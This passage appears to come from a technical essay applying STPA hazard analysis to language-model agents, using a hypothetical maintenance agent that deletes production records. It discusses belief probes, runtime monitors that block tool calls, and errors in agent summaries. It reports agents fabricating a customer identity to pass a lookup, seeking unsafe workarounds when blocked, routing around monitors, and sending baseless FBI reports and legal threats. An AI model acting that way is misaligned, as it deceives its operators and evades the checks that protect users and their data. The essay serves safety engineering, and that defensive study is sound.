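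Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model fetches such a fact. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink without seeing what the other does, and a question then asks what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B and 80 examples that it answered correctly. In one example, the correct answer was coffee and the other drink was beer. A second story, with the characters in reverse order, had the answer tea. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second story into the first. When they did this at layer 56 or later, the answer became tea, as expected. Between layers 34 and 52, it became beer, which was the answer to neither story. At those layers the activations evidently contained a pointer to a position in the story, and the network looked up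 the drink at that position only later. A probe for "tea" at those layers would therefore not find it.

The stories also show that activations can represent beliefs that are not the model's own. If an engineer's message makes clear that the engineer thinks the connection leads to the test copy, a probe on the agent's activations could detect that belief while the agent acts on a different one.

Models may also track the same process in different ways. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of reshufflings. The models consistently learned one of two methods, neither of which applies the shuffles one at a time. Some combined neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on. Others first determined whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then worked out which of the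 remaining orders was correct. The method sometimes made a large difference on long sequences, and which one a model learned depended largely on chance. Two models trained with the same recipe can therefore come to hold false beliefs in different ways.

Tang and colleagues found a shortcut that explains some false beliefs. When the text removes an object from a box, the network attaches a "removed" tag to the object itself and later suppresses that object, whichever box the question is about. This works as long as each object exists only once, which was always true in the standard test. They predicted three situations in which the shortcut should fail and wrote 300 examples of each.

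| Situation | Wrongly omitted, CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly omitted, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag from the activations brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, and in 24% and 50% of those in the third. The maintenance agent would make an equivalent error if it deleted the "test" records from the test copy and then treated the production records as gone too. In a loss scenario, "the agent does not distinguish a deletion in one database from a deletion in both" would be a better entry than "the agent lost track of the records", because it would give an engineer a specific fault to test and repair.

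### When stored knowledge and the context disagree

The two halves of the process model can also conflict. Training may have left the maintenance agent with a strong expectation that records marked "test" are disposable, while its context includes an explanation that at this company they belong to customers in a trial programme. On the text view only the explanation counts as a belief, and on Barrett and colleagues' definition only the expectation does. Whether the agent deletes the records depends on how the network processes both.

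*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a way to think about this, in which a model weighs possible concepts $c$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

The context $x$ acts through the second factor, which is high for concepts that make the text likely. The first factor is a concept's weight before the context is considered, and researchers can shift it by adding a fixed vector to the activations. Suppose the odds after training are 9 to 1 that "test" records are disposable. A line of context that is 20 times as likely if the records belong to real customers changes the odds to 9 to 20, which is a 69% probability that they do. If the line is only twice as likely, the odds are 9 to 2 and the agent would still treat the records as disposable. The paper's example is a model taking on a persona, so applying the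 account to facts about a database is an extrapolation.

Experiments with factual questions suggest that a false context is more persuasive when it includes supporting evidence. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested models on facts such as capitals, official languages and company founders. Models almost always gave the false answer when a whole paragraph of coherent evidence supported it. Merely substituting one name for another was less effective at overriding what they had learned.

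Stored knowledge can still interfere when a model follows the text in its prompt instead. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that call for different kinds of knowledge. Every model did worse when the right response contradicted what it had learned, except on tasks that required no knowledge. On tasks that called for stored knowledge, a conflicting passage also lowered performance, though less so when the passage was implausible. But plausibility didn't always determine the effect, and the same passage could help or harm depending on what the task required.

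For the maintenance agent, this suggests that a terse note such as "test = trial customers" may not be enough, and that an engineer should compare it with a fuller explanation by counting the agent's deletions with each. It also suggests that a well-written but false document, such as an outdated manual, could override something the model had learned correctly.

### Information that is present but unused

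The most serious objection to reading a process model from activations is that a network may contain correct information but base its output on something else. Tang and colleagues report an unusually clear case. Their probes detected the effect of removing an object from a box in two sets of activations. Those at the box number correctly indicated which object had left which box. Those at the object's name carried a cruder signal, and the probe was somewhat less accurate there. Erasing the signal at the object's name affected whether the model named the removed object, but erasing the information at the box number did not. An analyst who had probed only the box number would have concluded that the model's belief was right, even though its answers depended on the other signal.

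Interventions are the standard reply, and they revealed the problem here. They also confirmed that the board in Othello-GPT and the pointers in Prakash and colleagues' stories affect the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that they could both detect and shift a model's judgement of how happy or sad a story was as the model read it. But a probe result without an intervention is weak evidence of a belief. For example, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that, in six models, a linear probe on the activations can predict whether a task requires a tool, even when the model fails to act accordingly. The probe ranks a task that requires a tool above one that doesn't 89% to 96% of the time. The researchers labelled a task as requiring a tool if the model failed it without one, so the probe may be detecting that the task is hard rather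 than a belief that a tool would help.

Two studies of an agent come closer to what a hazard analyst needs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through a grid of walls. From its activations they decoded a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, added a key and a locked door and measured how well each move fitted the decoded belief:

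$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $q$ is the decoded belief about the state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $g$ estimates how much the agent values a state. The gap $R$ is zero if the agent chose the best action given its belief, even if that belief was false.

In STPA's terms, this would separate a process-model flaw from a faulty control algorithm. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes production records. If the probe indicates that the agent believed it was connected to the test copy, $R$ is small and the flaw is in the process model. If the probe indicates that the agent believed it was connected to production, and the agent assigns a low value to damaged production data as an outcome, $R$ is large and the fault is in the control algorithm. Under the text view, an analyst could not tell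 these faults apart when the context named production and the agent deleted the records anyway.

The measurements are rough. The estimate of $g$ predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before it reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, with four moves to choose from. Part of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the agent values. The gap shrank from 0.467 to 0.268 during the reasoning, while the probe's accuracy on the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The agent may no longer have needed its position by then, because its preferred move had typically settled about halfway through. A probe placed just before the action can therefore miss information the agent used earlier, and placing it before the question can be too early.

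Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They could seldom redirect the agent by editing its activations, but those edits targeted a signal of how decided the agent was, not its belief about the grid, so their low success rate doesn't show that the agent wasn't using that belief.

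### Toy tasks and closed models

Othello-GPT has eight layers and handles only one game, so a sceptic can doubt that it is a guide to a commercial agent. The evidence now covers larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven model families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found stronger support for the original conclusion. Prakash and colleagues found their lookup mechanism in a model with 405 billion parameters. The tasks are still very different from an agent's work. They involve boxes, drinks and grids, the texts are short, and the researchers know the correct state exactly. Current agents also run on much more capable models. The techniques probably carry over, since they assume little about the task, but the particular findings may not, because results can differ between models. For example, Llama-3.1-70B hardly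 ever lost track of the peach, while CodeLlama-13B did so in most cases.

Access is a more practical obstacle. Companies usually offer their strongest models through an interface that returns text and no activations, so only the developer can probe or patch them. Outside analysts can do both with open-weight models, even if they lack the hardware to run them. Prakash and colleagues, for example, ran their largest model through a remote research service. Barrett and colleagues consider such techniques better suited to development than to operation. But a linear probe takes almost no compute, so a company that hosts its own model could run one before every deletion.

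An analyst without access to a model's weights and activations can still use what others find inside open models. Tang and colleagues discovered the "removed" tag by examining activations, but the three tests that exposed its effects are ordinary text that anyone can send to any model. The results have to come from the model the agent uses, because the two models they tested had failure rates as far apart as 62% and 1%.

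## The view that the process model belongs to the software and people around the model

A third option is to attribute no beliefs to the language model. On this view, it is a component that proposes actions, some of which will be wrong, and the process models that matter for safety belong to the scaffold, monitors, operators and designers.

The case for this view starts from the purpose of a process model in STPA. Analysts use it to find false beliefs so that somebody can change how the controller came to hold them. An engineer can specify what a variable in a scaffold means, choose the source that sets it, test what happens when it is wrong, and correct it. To correct an operator's false belief, the engineer can change a display or a training course. The engineer can also edit a language model's context or retrain the network, but neither change is sure to affect the model's decision. Correct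 information can be present in the model's context or activations without influencing its answer.

Mylius (2025) gives a related reason in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The study of how a model works internally is a separate research field, but hazards can also come from events and interactions in the system around the model, and Mylius considers STPA useful at that level.

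### Where published analyses place the flaws

In the loss scenarios Mylius works through, the process-model flaws belong to people, designers or the scaffold, and none to the language model. This doesn't follow from the definitions, because Mylius allows a language-model agent to be a controller.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat the language model as an unreliable component. For their example, a chatbot that recommends walking trails, they used GPT-4o to help list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. Their controllers are whatever enforces safety constraints, such as input checks, monitoring and human oversight. They examined one control action in detail, in which data scientists change the model's version or prompts. This could go wrong because the data scientists trust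 a new version without checking how it works with the rest of the system, or because they have more data than they can handle. Barrett and colleagues also make people the controllers.

Analyses from 2026 give the model a larger role. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own tool, in which a language model drafts hazard analyses. Their controllers include the model, the software that validates its drafts, a component that compares several models' answers, a gate on exporting reports, and an engineer. But they tie every constraint they derive to the code that enforces it. For example, one hazard is that somebody emails a report that still contains errors, so the export gate blocks PDF creation and emailing until the errors are gone or the engineer writes down a reason to override it.

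*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* goes further by treating an AI coding agent as one of three controllers and listing its mistaken beliefs alongside people's as causes. For example, a controller's internal model of the task may be broader or narrower than intended. The analysts link this cause to an engineer changing permissions that were already appropriate and to the agent running shell commands outside its task. They also link outdated feedback to both people and the agent. A language model generated about 250 detailed scenarios and a second instance grouped them, so the list contains candidate causes rather than observed flaws.

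The choice is therefore up to the analyst, and the earlier analyses are weak evidence that language models have no process model, because an analyst who classes the model as an unreliable component won't look for a false belief in it. An analyst can also describe any mistake a language model makes as a designer's false belief that the model wouldn't make it. If the maintenance agent deletes production records, the analyst can truthfully say that "the designers wrongly assumed that the agent would check its connection". Since the analyst could write a sentence like this for every possible error, it helps an engineer no more than the phrase "flawed process model". Anyone who holds this view needs a way to get from such a sentence to a specific change in the software.

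### From a hazard to a rule on tool calls

Doshi and colleagues supply one. Their calendar agent can list events, update an event and send an email. They derive its rules in four steps:

1. *Values and losses.* The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Other people at a meeting value timely notice, so a delay in hearing about a change is a loss too.
2. *Behaviour that could cause the losses.* The agent might put private details in an email, or move a meeting without telling anyone.
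3. *Requirements.* Notification emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly notify everyone attending of any change.
4. *Specifications.* Event details are private to non-attendees, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Each update must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

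A language model might not follow the requirements in step three, and software can't verify them as written. Software can check the specifications in step four, because these cover only where data goes and the order of tool calls. Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four tiers. Software outside the agent intercepts each tool call before it runs. It blocks some sequences of calls, requires others, allows others without asking the user, and refers the rest to the user.

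To apply the privacy rule, this software needs a record of which data is private. Doshi and colleagues propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool would have to carry labels stating what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. These labels are the declared variables that a language model lacks. A "private" label on an appointment's title is a belief about that title that an engineer can look up.

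They tested the design in Alloy, a formal modelling language whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules it found none, and harmless sequences, such as moving a meeting and emailing the participants, remained possible. This is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are correct. The test doesn't show how often labels are correct in practice, because it involved no language model and the software to enforce the rules on real agents had not yet been built.

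### A record that blocks the deletion

The maintenance agent needs a rule about which database it is connected to. A close model for it comes from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, whose system monitors an airline's customer service agent. The airline allows the agent to cancel a reservation only if the customer has not yet flown any part of it. He and colleagues write this as

$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c':\text{NoFlown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.\mathit{rid} = c.\mathit{rid} \,\wedge\, c'.r = \text{true}$$

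For every cancellation $c$ there must be an earlier check $c'$, on the same reservation number $\mathit{rid}$, whose result $r$ confirmed that no flight had been flown. The monitor keeps a log of all tool calls and their results. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor adds it provisionally to the log, tests the formula, and blocks the call if the formula is false.

Suppose the company gives the maintenance agent a tool called Identify. It reads a unique number from the connected database and looks that number up in the company's register of databases. The corresponding rule for a deletion $d$ is

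$$\forall d:\text{Delete}\;\; \exists i:\text{Identify}.\;\; i \prec d \,\wedge\, i.\mathit{conn} = d.\mathit{conn} \,\wedge\, i.r = \text{test}$$

The agent proposes to delete the records marked "test". The monitor finds no earlier Identify call on this connection and blocks the deletion. The agent calls Identify, which returns "production". If the agent proposes the deletion again, the monitor blocks it again, regardless of what the context implies about the connection, what a probe would read from the activations, or which output is sampled. The engineer's mistaken request can't affect the monitor's record of the connection, because only a result from Identify can set it.

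If the scaffold points a connection at another database after the agent has called Identify, the old result still satisfies the rule's formula. The company could close this gap by giving every newly opened connection a new number. Better still, the scaffold could run Identify itself immediately before each deletion, so the check doesn't depend on the agent calling it.

In STPA's terms, the engineers have added a second controller, whose process model is the log and the register. The agent's unsafe control action stays on the list, and the analysts add another: *the monitor approves the delete command for records marked "test" while the connection leads to the production database.* Because the monitor's variables are declared, the analysts can investigate this action as they would the autobrake's.

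### When the record is wrong

The monitor's record can be wrong for the same reasons as any other process model. Suppose the production database fails and an engineer puts the test copy into service in its place, but nobody updates the register. Identify returns "test", the monitor approves the deletion, and customers lose their data. After the loss, an investigator would find the error in the register much faster than one in a language model.

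A record can also be false because the agent supplied the information behind it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop in which a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent called the customer lookup tool with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted them and gave the agent access to an account. Software that recorded "customer identified" after every successful lookup would have recorded a falsehood. The paper proposes a gate that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in the results of earlier tool calls. For the maintenance agent, the equivalent precaution is to have Identify read the database's number directly instead of accepting a name from the agent.

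The rules themselves may be wrong. He and colleagues had a language model draft theirs from policy documents, then checked them by hand, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they audited their results, they still found that they had encoded some rules incorrectly and omitted others.

Errors of this kind are easy to overlook because a wrong formula can be well formed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The result was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a planning problem isn't a safety rule, so current rates for rules like the one on deletions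 may be far better. However, a monitor with a well-formed but wrong rule can still report no violations while the agent does harm.

A correct rule can also cover too little. The deletion rule checks which database is connected, but not whether a backup has finished or whether some records in the test copy are worth keeping. The monitor has variables only for facts that somebody thought to include. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a narrow task, partly because the requirements for a general-purpose agent are too hard to spell out.

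Rules can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a paper on the precision of such guards, cites a replay of recorded agent runs in which 29.3% of the harmless runs triggered generic rules. An out-of-date record is a reason to check again, but the action may still be safe.

### What blocking does to the task

A refusal can itself be an unsafe control action. If the test copy contains real personal details, a monitor that wrongly blocks their deletion leaves those details exposed. Even when a refusal is harmless, it may keep the agent from finishing its work.

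Dantas and colleagues' survey cites a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They list "enforcement reduces" safe success among the field's principal claims, but rate the evidence for it "very low", their lowest rating. They attribute the reduction to agents finding other unsafe routes once the first was blocked.

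The study, Sah and colleagues' *The Verifier Tax*, doesn't support that reading. It used two small open-weight models on simulated airline and retail tasks, with 2,970 runs in total. In one version, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In another, the same model planned each step, then checked each proposed action against the company's policy before it ran. The table compares these two versions.

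| Model and tasks | Completed, unchecked | Completed, checked | Completed without a violation, unchecked | Completed without a violation, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the check, and the check never lowered it. Total completion fell in only one of the four cases. Agents also took unsafe routes without being blocked, since the calls of the agent that made up John Doe ran unchecked.

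The 94% figure also needs care. It is the share of non-compliant proposals that the checker intercepted, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks only. Yet nearly all the retail tasks that this model completed with the checker in place contained a violation. The software let an action through after three rejections in a row, but that happened in only 28 runs, and only one of those succeeded. The checker must therefore have approved most of the actions that a separate audit later counted as violations. The study mainly documents a language model that failed to notice its own mistakes and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. It provides little evidence about checks like the one on deletions, which compare a recorded value with a fixed rule.

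He and colleagues tested checks of that kind on 207 tasks with four newer models. Their system has the agent write a formal plan before it acts, and an automatic prover tests the plan against the rules. The monitor then checks each call, and if it blocks one, the agent can return to the plan for a permitted alternative. No run violated a rule, but this was almost guaranteed because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation.

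With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation. The unguarded agent completed 46.5%, and an agent with AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that has no plan to fall back on, completed 37.7%. So blocking reduced completions when the agent had no guidance on what to do next. The system's own monitor also contributed to the improvement, in addition to the plan. On airline tasks, He and colleagues added the monitor last, to a version that already had verified plans. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash, and total completion didn't fall for either model.

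On a third set of tasks, which involved files, documents and terminal commands, the full system lowered Opus 4.6's completion rate from 30.2% to 18.6%. The unguarded model completed only 11.6% of the tasks without a violation, however, so the system increased the amount of work done within the rules. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much harm the violations do, and it clearly would be for a maintenance agent that can erase customer accounts.

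Blocking an action can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on tool arguments and database state can raise task success by stopping an early action that would silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one as the model writes it. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

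The maintenance agent's monitor should therefore do more than block the deletion. It could also return the result from Identify, state that the deletion is permitted only on the test copy, and offer a tool that opens the right connection. The monitor has to cover every route to the data, because if the agent's query tool accepts any database command, the agent could send the deletion through that tool instead. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes such workarounds in its list of causes.

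A monitor that can block an early deletion still can't make the agent delete personal details it has overlooked. He et al. partly address such omissions for duties that somebody has written down, such as reading a file back after writing it. They check in advance that every successful path through the plan includes the required follow-up steps, and they check for unmet obligations when the agent tries to finish.

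Some decisions will still go to a person, whose process model then matters as much as the monitor's. Doshi and colleagues reserve confirmation for ambiguous or high-stakes actions because, they warn, people who receive too many requests become used to them. The content of the request matters too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how a code reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently. If the maintenance agent's request reads "Clear old records from the test copy?", the operator is likely to make the same mistake as the agent. The scaffold should write the request itself and include the database's name, taken from Identify, and the number of records the deletion would remove.

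## False and outdated information in the context

A monitor can stop a wrong deletion whatever the agent believes, but engineers can't write a rule for every fact an agent relies on. To prevent the errors that no rule covers, they have to find out how the agent's beliefs become false. Two of Leveson and Thomas's four causes concern the information that reaches the controller, which may be incorrect, late or missing. In an aircraft, an analyst would start with the sensors and the wiring, but much of an agent's context is text that a model wrote, not sensor data.

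### How an agent's own words return as fact

An agent holds on to a decision by receiving its own earlier text again on the next call. The same loop preserves mistakes, in four steps:

1. The model writes something that it has no evidence for. It may invent a fact, or assume the usual value because nothing has supplied the real one.
2. The scaffold stores the sentence in the history or in a memory file.
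3. On a later call, the model receives the sentence along with genuine tool results and acts on it.
4. The result of that action enters the history too. If it is compatible with the invented fact, the fact now looks confirmed.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, measured how often models make things up while acting as agents. They ran agents on existing test tasks and looked for moments when a model is likely to invent something, such as when the agent can't answer a question or a button is missing. They saved the full context at each one, gave it to each model and had another model judge the next action. In one case, the agent has asked a colleague for the names of the people who attended a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. The context doesn't contain the answer, but DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the engineering department, while Gemini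 2.5 Flash asked the user.

The models that completed the whole test invented or misperceived something in 29% to 44% of cases. Current agents doing ordinary work probably do so much less often, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult moments and tested models from 2024 and 2025. The judging model's labels matched human labels only about 76% of the time.

In some cases, the agent acts as if an earlier action had worked when it had failed. For example, an agent clicks to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike Chen. The agent then sends Mark's password to Mike. When an action did not have its expected effect, error rates ranged from 21% to 56%. The autobrake can also act as if an earlier brake command had worked when it had not.

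Scaffolds can catch some errors by checking the format of a tool call, but an invented database name passes this check just as a real one does. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a newer benchmark for detecting hallucinations, therefore focuses on errors that pass such checks, including premises that an agent invents while planning.

An error in a model's history makes further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers put errors into models' histories and found that accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same problem. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions after mistakes had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes, and seeing an answer made models more confident even when it was wrong.

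Recognising the error doesn't always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes models that received a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft wrong, it did much worse than without a draft. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than without the draft.

### How a summary turns a guess into a fact

When a model compacts a long conversation into a summary, the tool results that could have exposed a mistake drop out of the context. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reports that 21 of 29 compaction prompts collected from widely used agent systems also ask for decisions or next steps. Summaries written from such prompts therefore mix tool results with the summarising model's judgements about what should happen next, and the agent can't tell them apart.

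A separate model checked 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote using the prompt of the agent system OpenClaw, looking for a source for each entry in the tool results or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers had no source, compared with 67.7% of the entries on remaining work. Both figures are upper limits, because the checking model tended to overlook sources. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

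Of 35 failed runs, 29 went wrong on an action that carried out a summary entry. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and tool results contradicted another three. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that plans from a summary will usually be carrying out some entry whether it succeeds or fails. Unsupported entries were also correct 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for supported ones.

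Removing the unsupported entries is a better test. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64.3% of tasks in all three attempts when it used ordinary summaries. With the unsupported entries deleted and the rest unchanged, it solved 73.2%. Without compaction it solved 78.6%, so the deletions recovered more than half of the loss from compaction. In three other combinations of model and benchmark, the gains were between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. The gains depended on the judge. When the summarising model judged its own entries, three of the four results were worse than with no deletions.

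Summaries also lose information. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction in real user sessions drops instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. If a dropped instruction existed only in the conversation, the agent can't recover it by rereading files.

The maintenance agent could destroy customer data in this way. The engineer asks it to clear out the records marked "test". Early on, the agent runs a few queries and writes, "This looks like the test copy." No tool result has named the database. An hour later the context is full, and the scaffold replaces the history with a summary that includes two lines, "Database: test copy" and "Next: delete records marked 'test'". The queries are gone, and so are the words "looks like". The agent then issues the delete command over a production connection.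 The loss scenario is:

*The maintenance agent provides the delete command for records marked "test" while its connection leads to the production database, because its summary names the test copy. The summarising model took that name from the agent's own guess, and no tool had identified the database.*

An engineer could have the scaffold fill in the database line itself from a fresh Identify result, or have it call Identify again after every compaction. The compaction prompt could also require a source for each line, such as "agent's guess" or "Identify".

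### False confirmations and tidied histories

False information can also come from a tool. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect by stopping an agent in AppWorld just after it had written something to a database. They then independently varied whether the tool's message indicated success or failure and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four combinations. The table gives the share of tasks the models completed.

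| | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

A false success message lowered completion by 17 points and a false failure message by 10. The false failure message also caused Claude Sonnet 5 to add a duplicate row in 51% of runs where the original write had added one, compared with 4% after a true success message. The combined effect was in the same direction in six other models, although for GPT-4o-mini it was too small to establish.

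After a false success message, the models repeated the write in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had been made, so they often discovered that the change was missing. The wording of the messages may also explain part of the results, because the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed.

False confirmations of this kind seem to be rare. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 successful writes had taken effect, so Pakhomov and colleagues had to create the mismatch themselves. More often, a tool correctly confirms that it saved a value, but the value itself is wrong. In a second environment, where agents look up values and enter them in a grid such as a weekly plan, they declared 1,074 runs finished. In 393 of these, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved.

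Pakhomov and colleagues then took 319 points at which an agent had just saved a wrong value, and edited the history without correcting the grid. When they added a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, agents got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a neutral note. Most of this gain was on the entry the note named. When they instead rewrote the agent's earlier action as though it had saved the right value, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%. Since agents did worse when the history hid the mistake, software that compacts or repairs a history should keep the record of an error until somebody has corrected its effects.

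### Whether self-written errors need a cause of their own

An analyst would naturally classify a false line in a summary as "incorrect information received", because the model does receive it. The analyst would then look for a faulty source outside the controller, even though every tool worked in the maintenance example.

Leveson and Thomas's more detailed lists offer three alternatives. A controller may assume that an earlier command succeeded, as the autobrake does. It may use a default value in place of feedback, which they list under information that never arrives. It may take a piece of information to represent something it doesn't, which they list under misinterpretation. An agent that mistakes its own guess for an observation fits this last description well.

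The right category also depends on what the analyst treats as the process model. If the text is the process model, the false line is itself the flaw, and the cause is whatever led a model to write it. If the activations are the process model, the line is an input, and "incorrect information" fits. If the process models belong to the software, the summariser is a separate component that passed on bad data. This last description works well when a separate call writes the summary, because the analyst can draw the summariser as its own box and ask what feedback it receives.

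STPA can therefore cover these errors without a fifth cause, but an analyst could easily miss them. The autobrake never receives its own brake command back as a wheel-speed reading, so the standard examples don't prompt analysts to look for a controller's own output among its inputs. It would help to add a checklist question about whether the controller wrote each piece of incorrect information, and on what evidence. The answer affects the repair, since a false tool result calls for a better tool and an unsupported note calls for a check on what enters the history.

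### Deliveries that had not arrived

Late information can start the same cycle. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent orders stock by email and instructs a second agent, standing in for a worker, to fill the machine. The supplier's confirmation includes an expected delivery date, but the goods may not arrive until later that day, when the agent receives another email.

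In failed runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent acted as though the goods had arrived as soon as the delivery date came. It ordered restocking in the morning and got an error because the goods weren't in the inventory yet, then looked for another explanation. Nothing in the confirmation email was false, but the agent had used a prediction in place of feedback that was still on its way. It could have recovered by waiting for the second email or checking the inventory again.

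The text the agent wrote next made recovery harder. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced by email that the business had closed, but the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent now believed the business no longer existed, so it treated the fee as theft and emailed the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money without sending anything. It then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats every day.

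The models are all old by now, and each had only five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made more money on average than the one person who tried the task. Long contexts don't seem to explain the failures, because the time when a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the time when it stopped making sales (0.17 across nine models). In *AutoVend* (2026), which puts one agent in charge of 20 machines, four of five newer agents still did worse than a simple rule-based program, though mistaken deliveries may not be the reason.

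### The gap between checking and acting

Every observation is slightly out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Security specialists call an error of this kind "time of check to time of use": a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. If relevant changes occur at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the probability that at least one has occurred during a gap of length $\Delta$ is

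$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta}$$

Suppose the database behind a connection changes once a month on average. A check that is 20 seconds old will be wrong about once in 130,000 times. After two hours the probability is 0.3%, and after a week it is 21%. These figures assume that the changes are independent of the agent. An attacker can time a change to fall between the agent's check and its action, and the agent's own work may also trigger one.

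Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 multi-step tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of them, the agent reads something in one step and relies on it in a later one, even though it could have changed in between. This figure counts tasks where the error is possible, so it doesn't measure how often agents make it.

One of their remedies combined the checking tool and the acting tool into one, so that the model doesn't run in between. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. They also tried rewriting the user's request and monitoring for risky sequences of calls. With all three remedies, the share of runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only two or three tasks. The monitor, which relied on tool descriptions alone, detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's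 own plans.

A web page can also change while a model processes it and chooses where to click, which may take several seconds or longer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that an agent cannot check a page and click on it in one indivisible step, and proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites work that found this problem in ten open-source browser agents.

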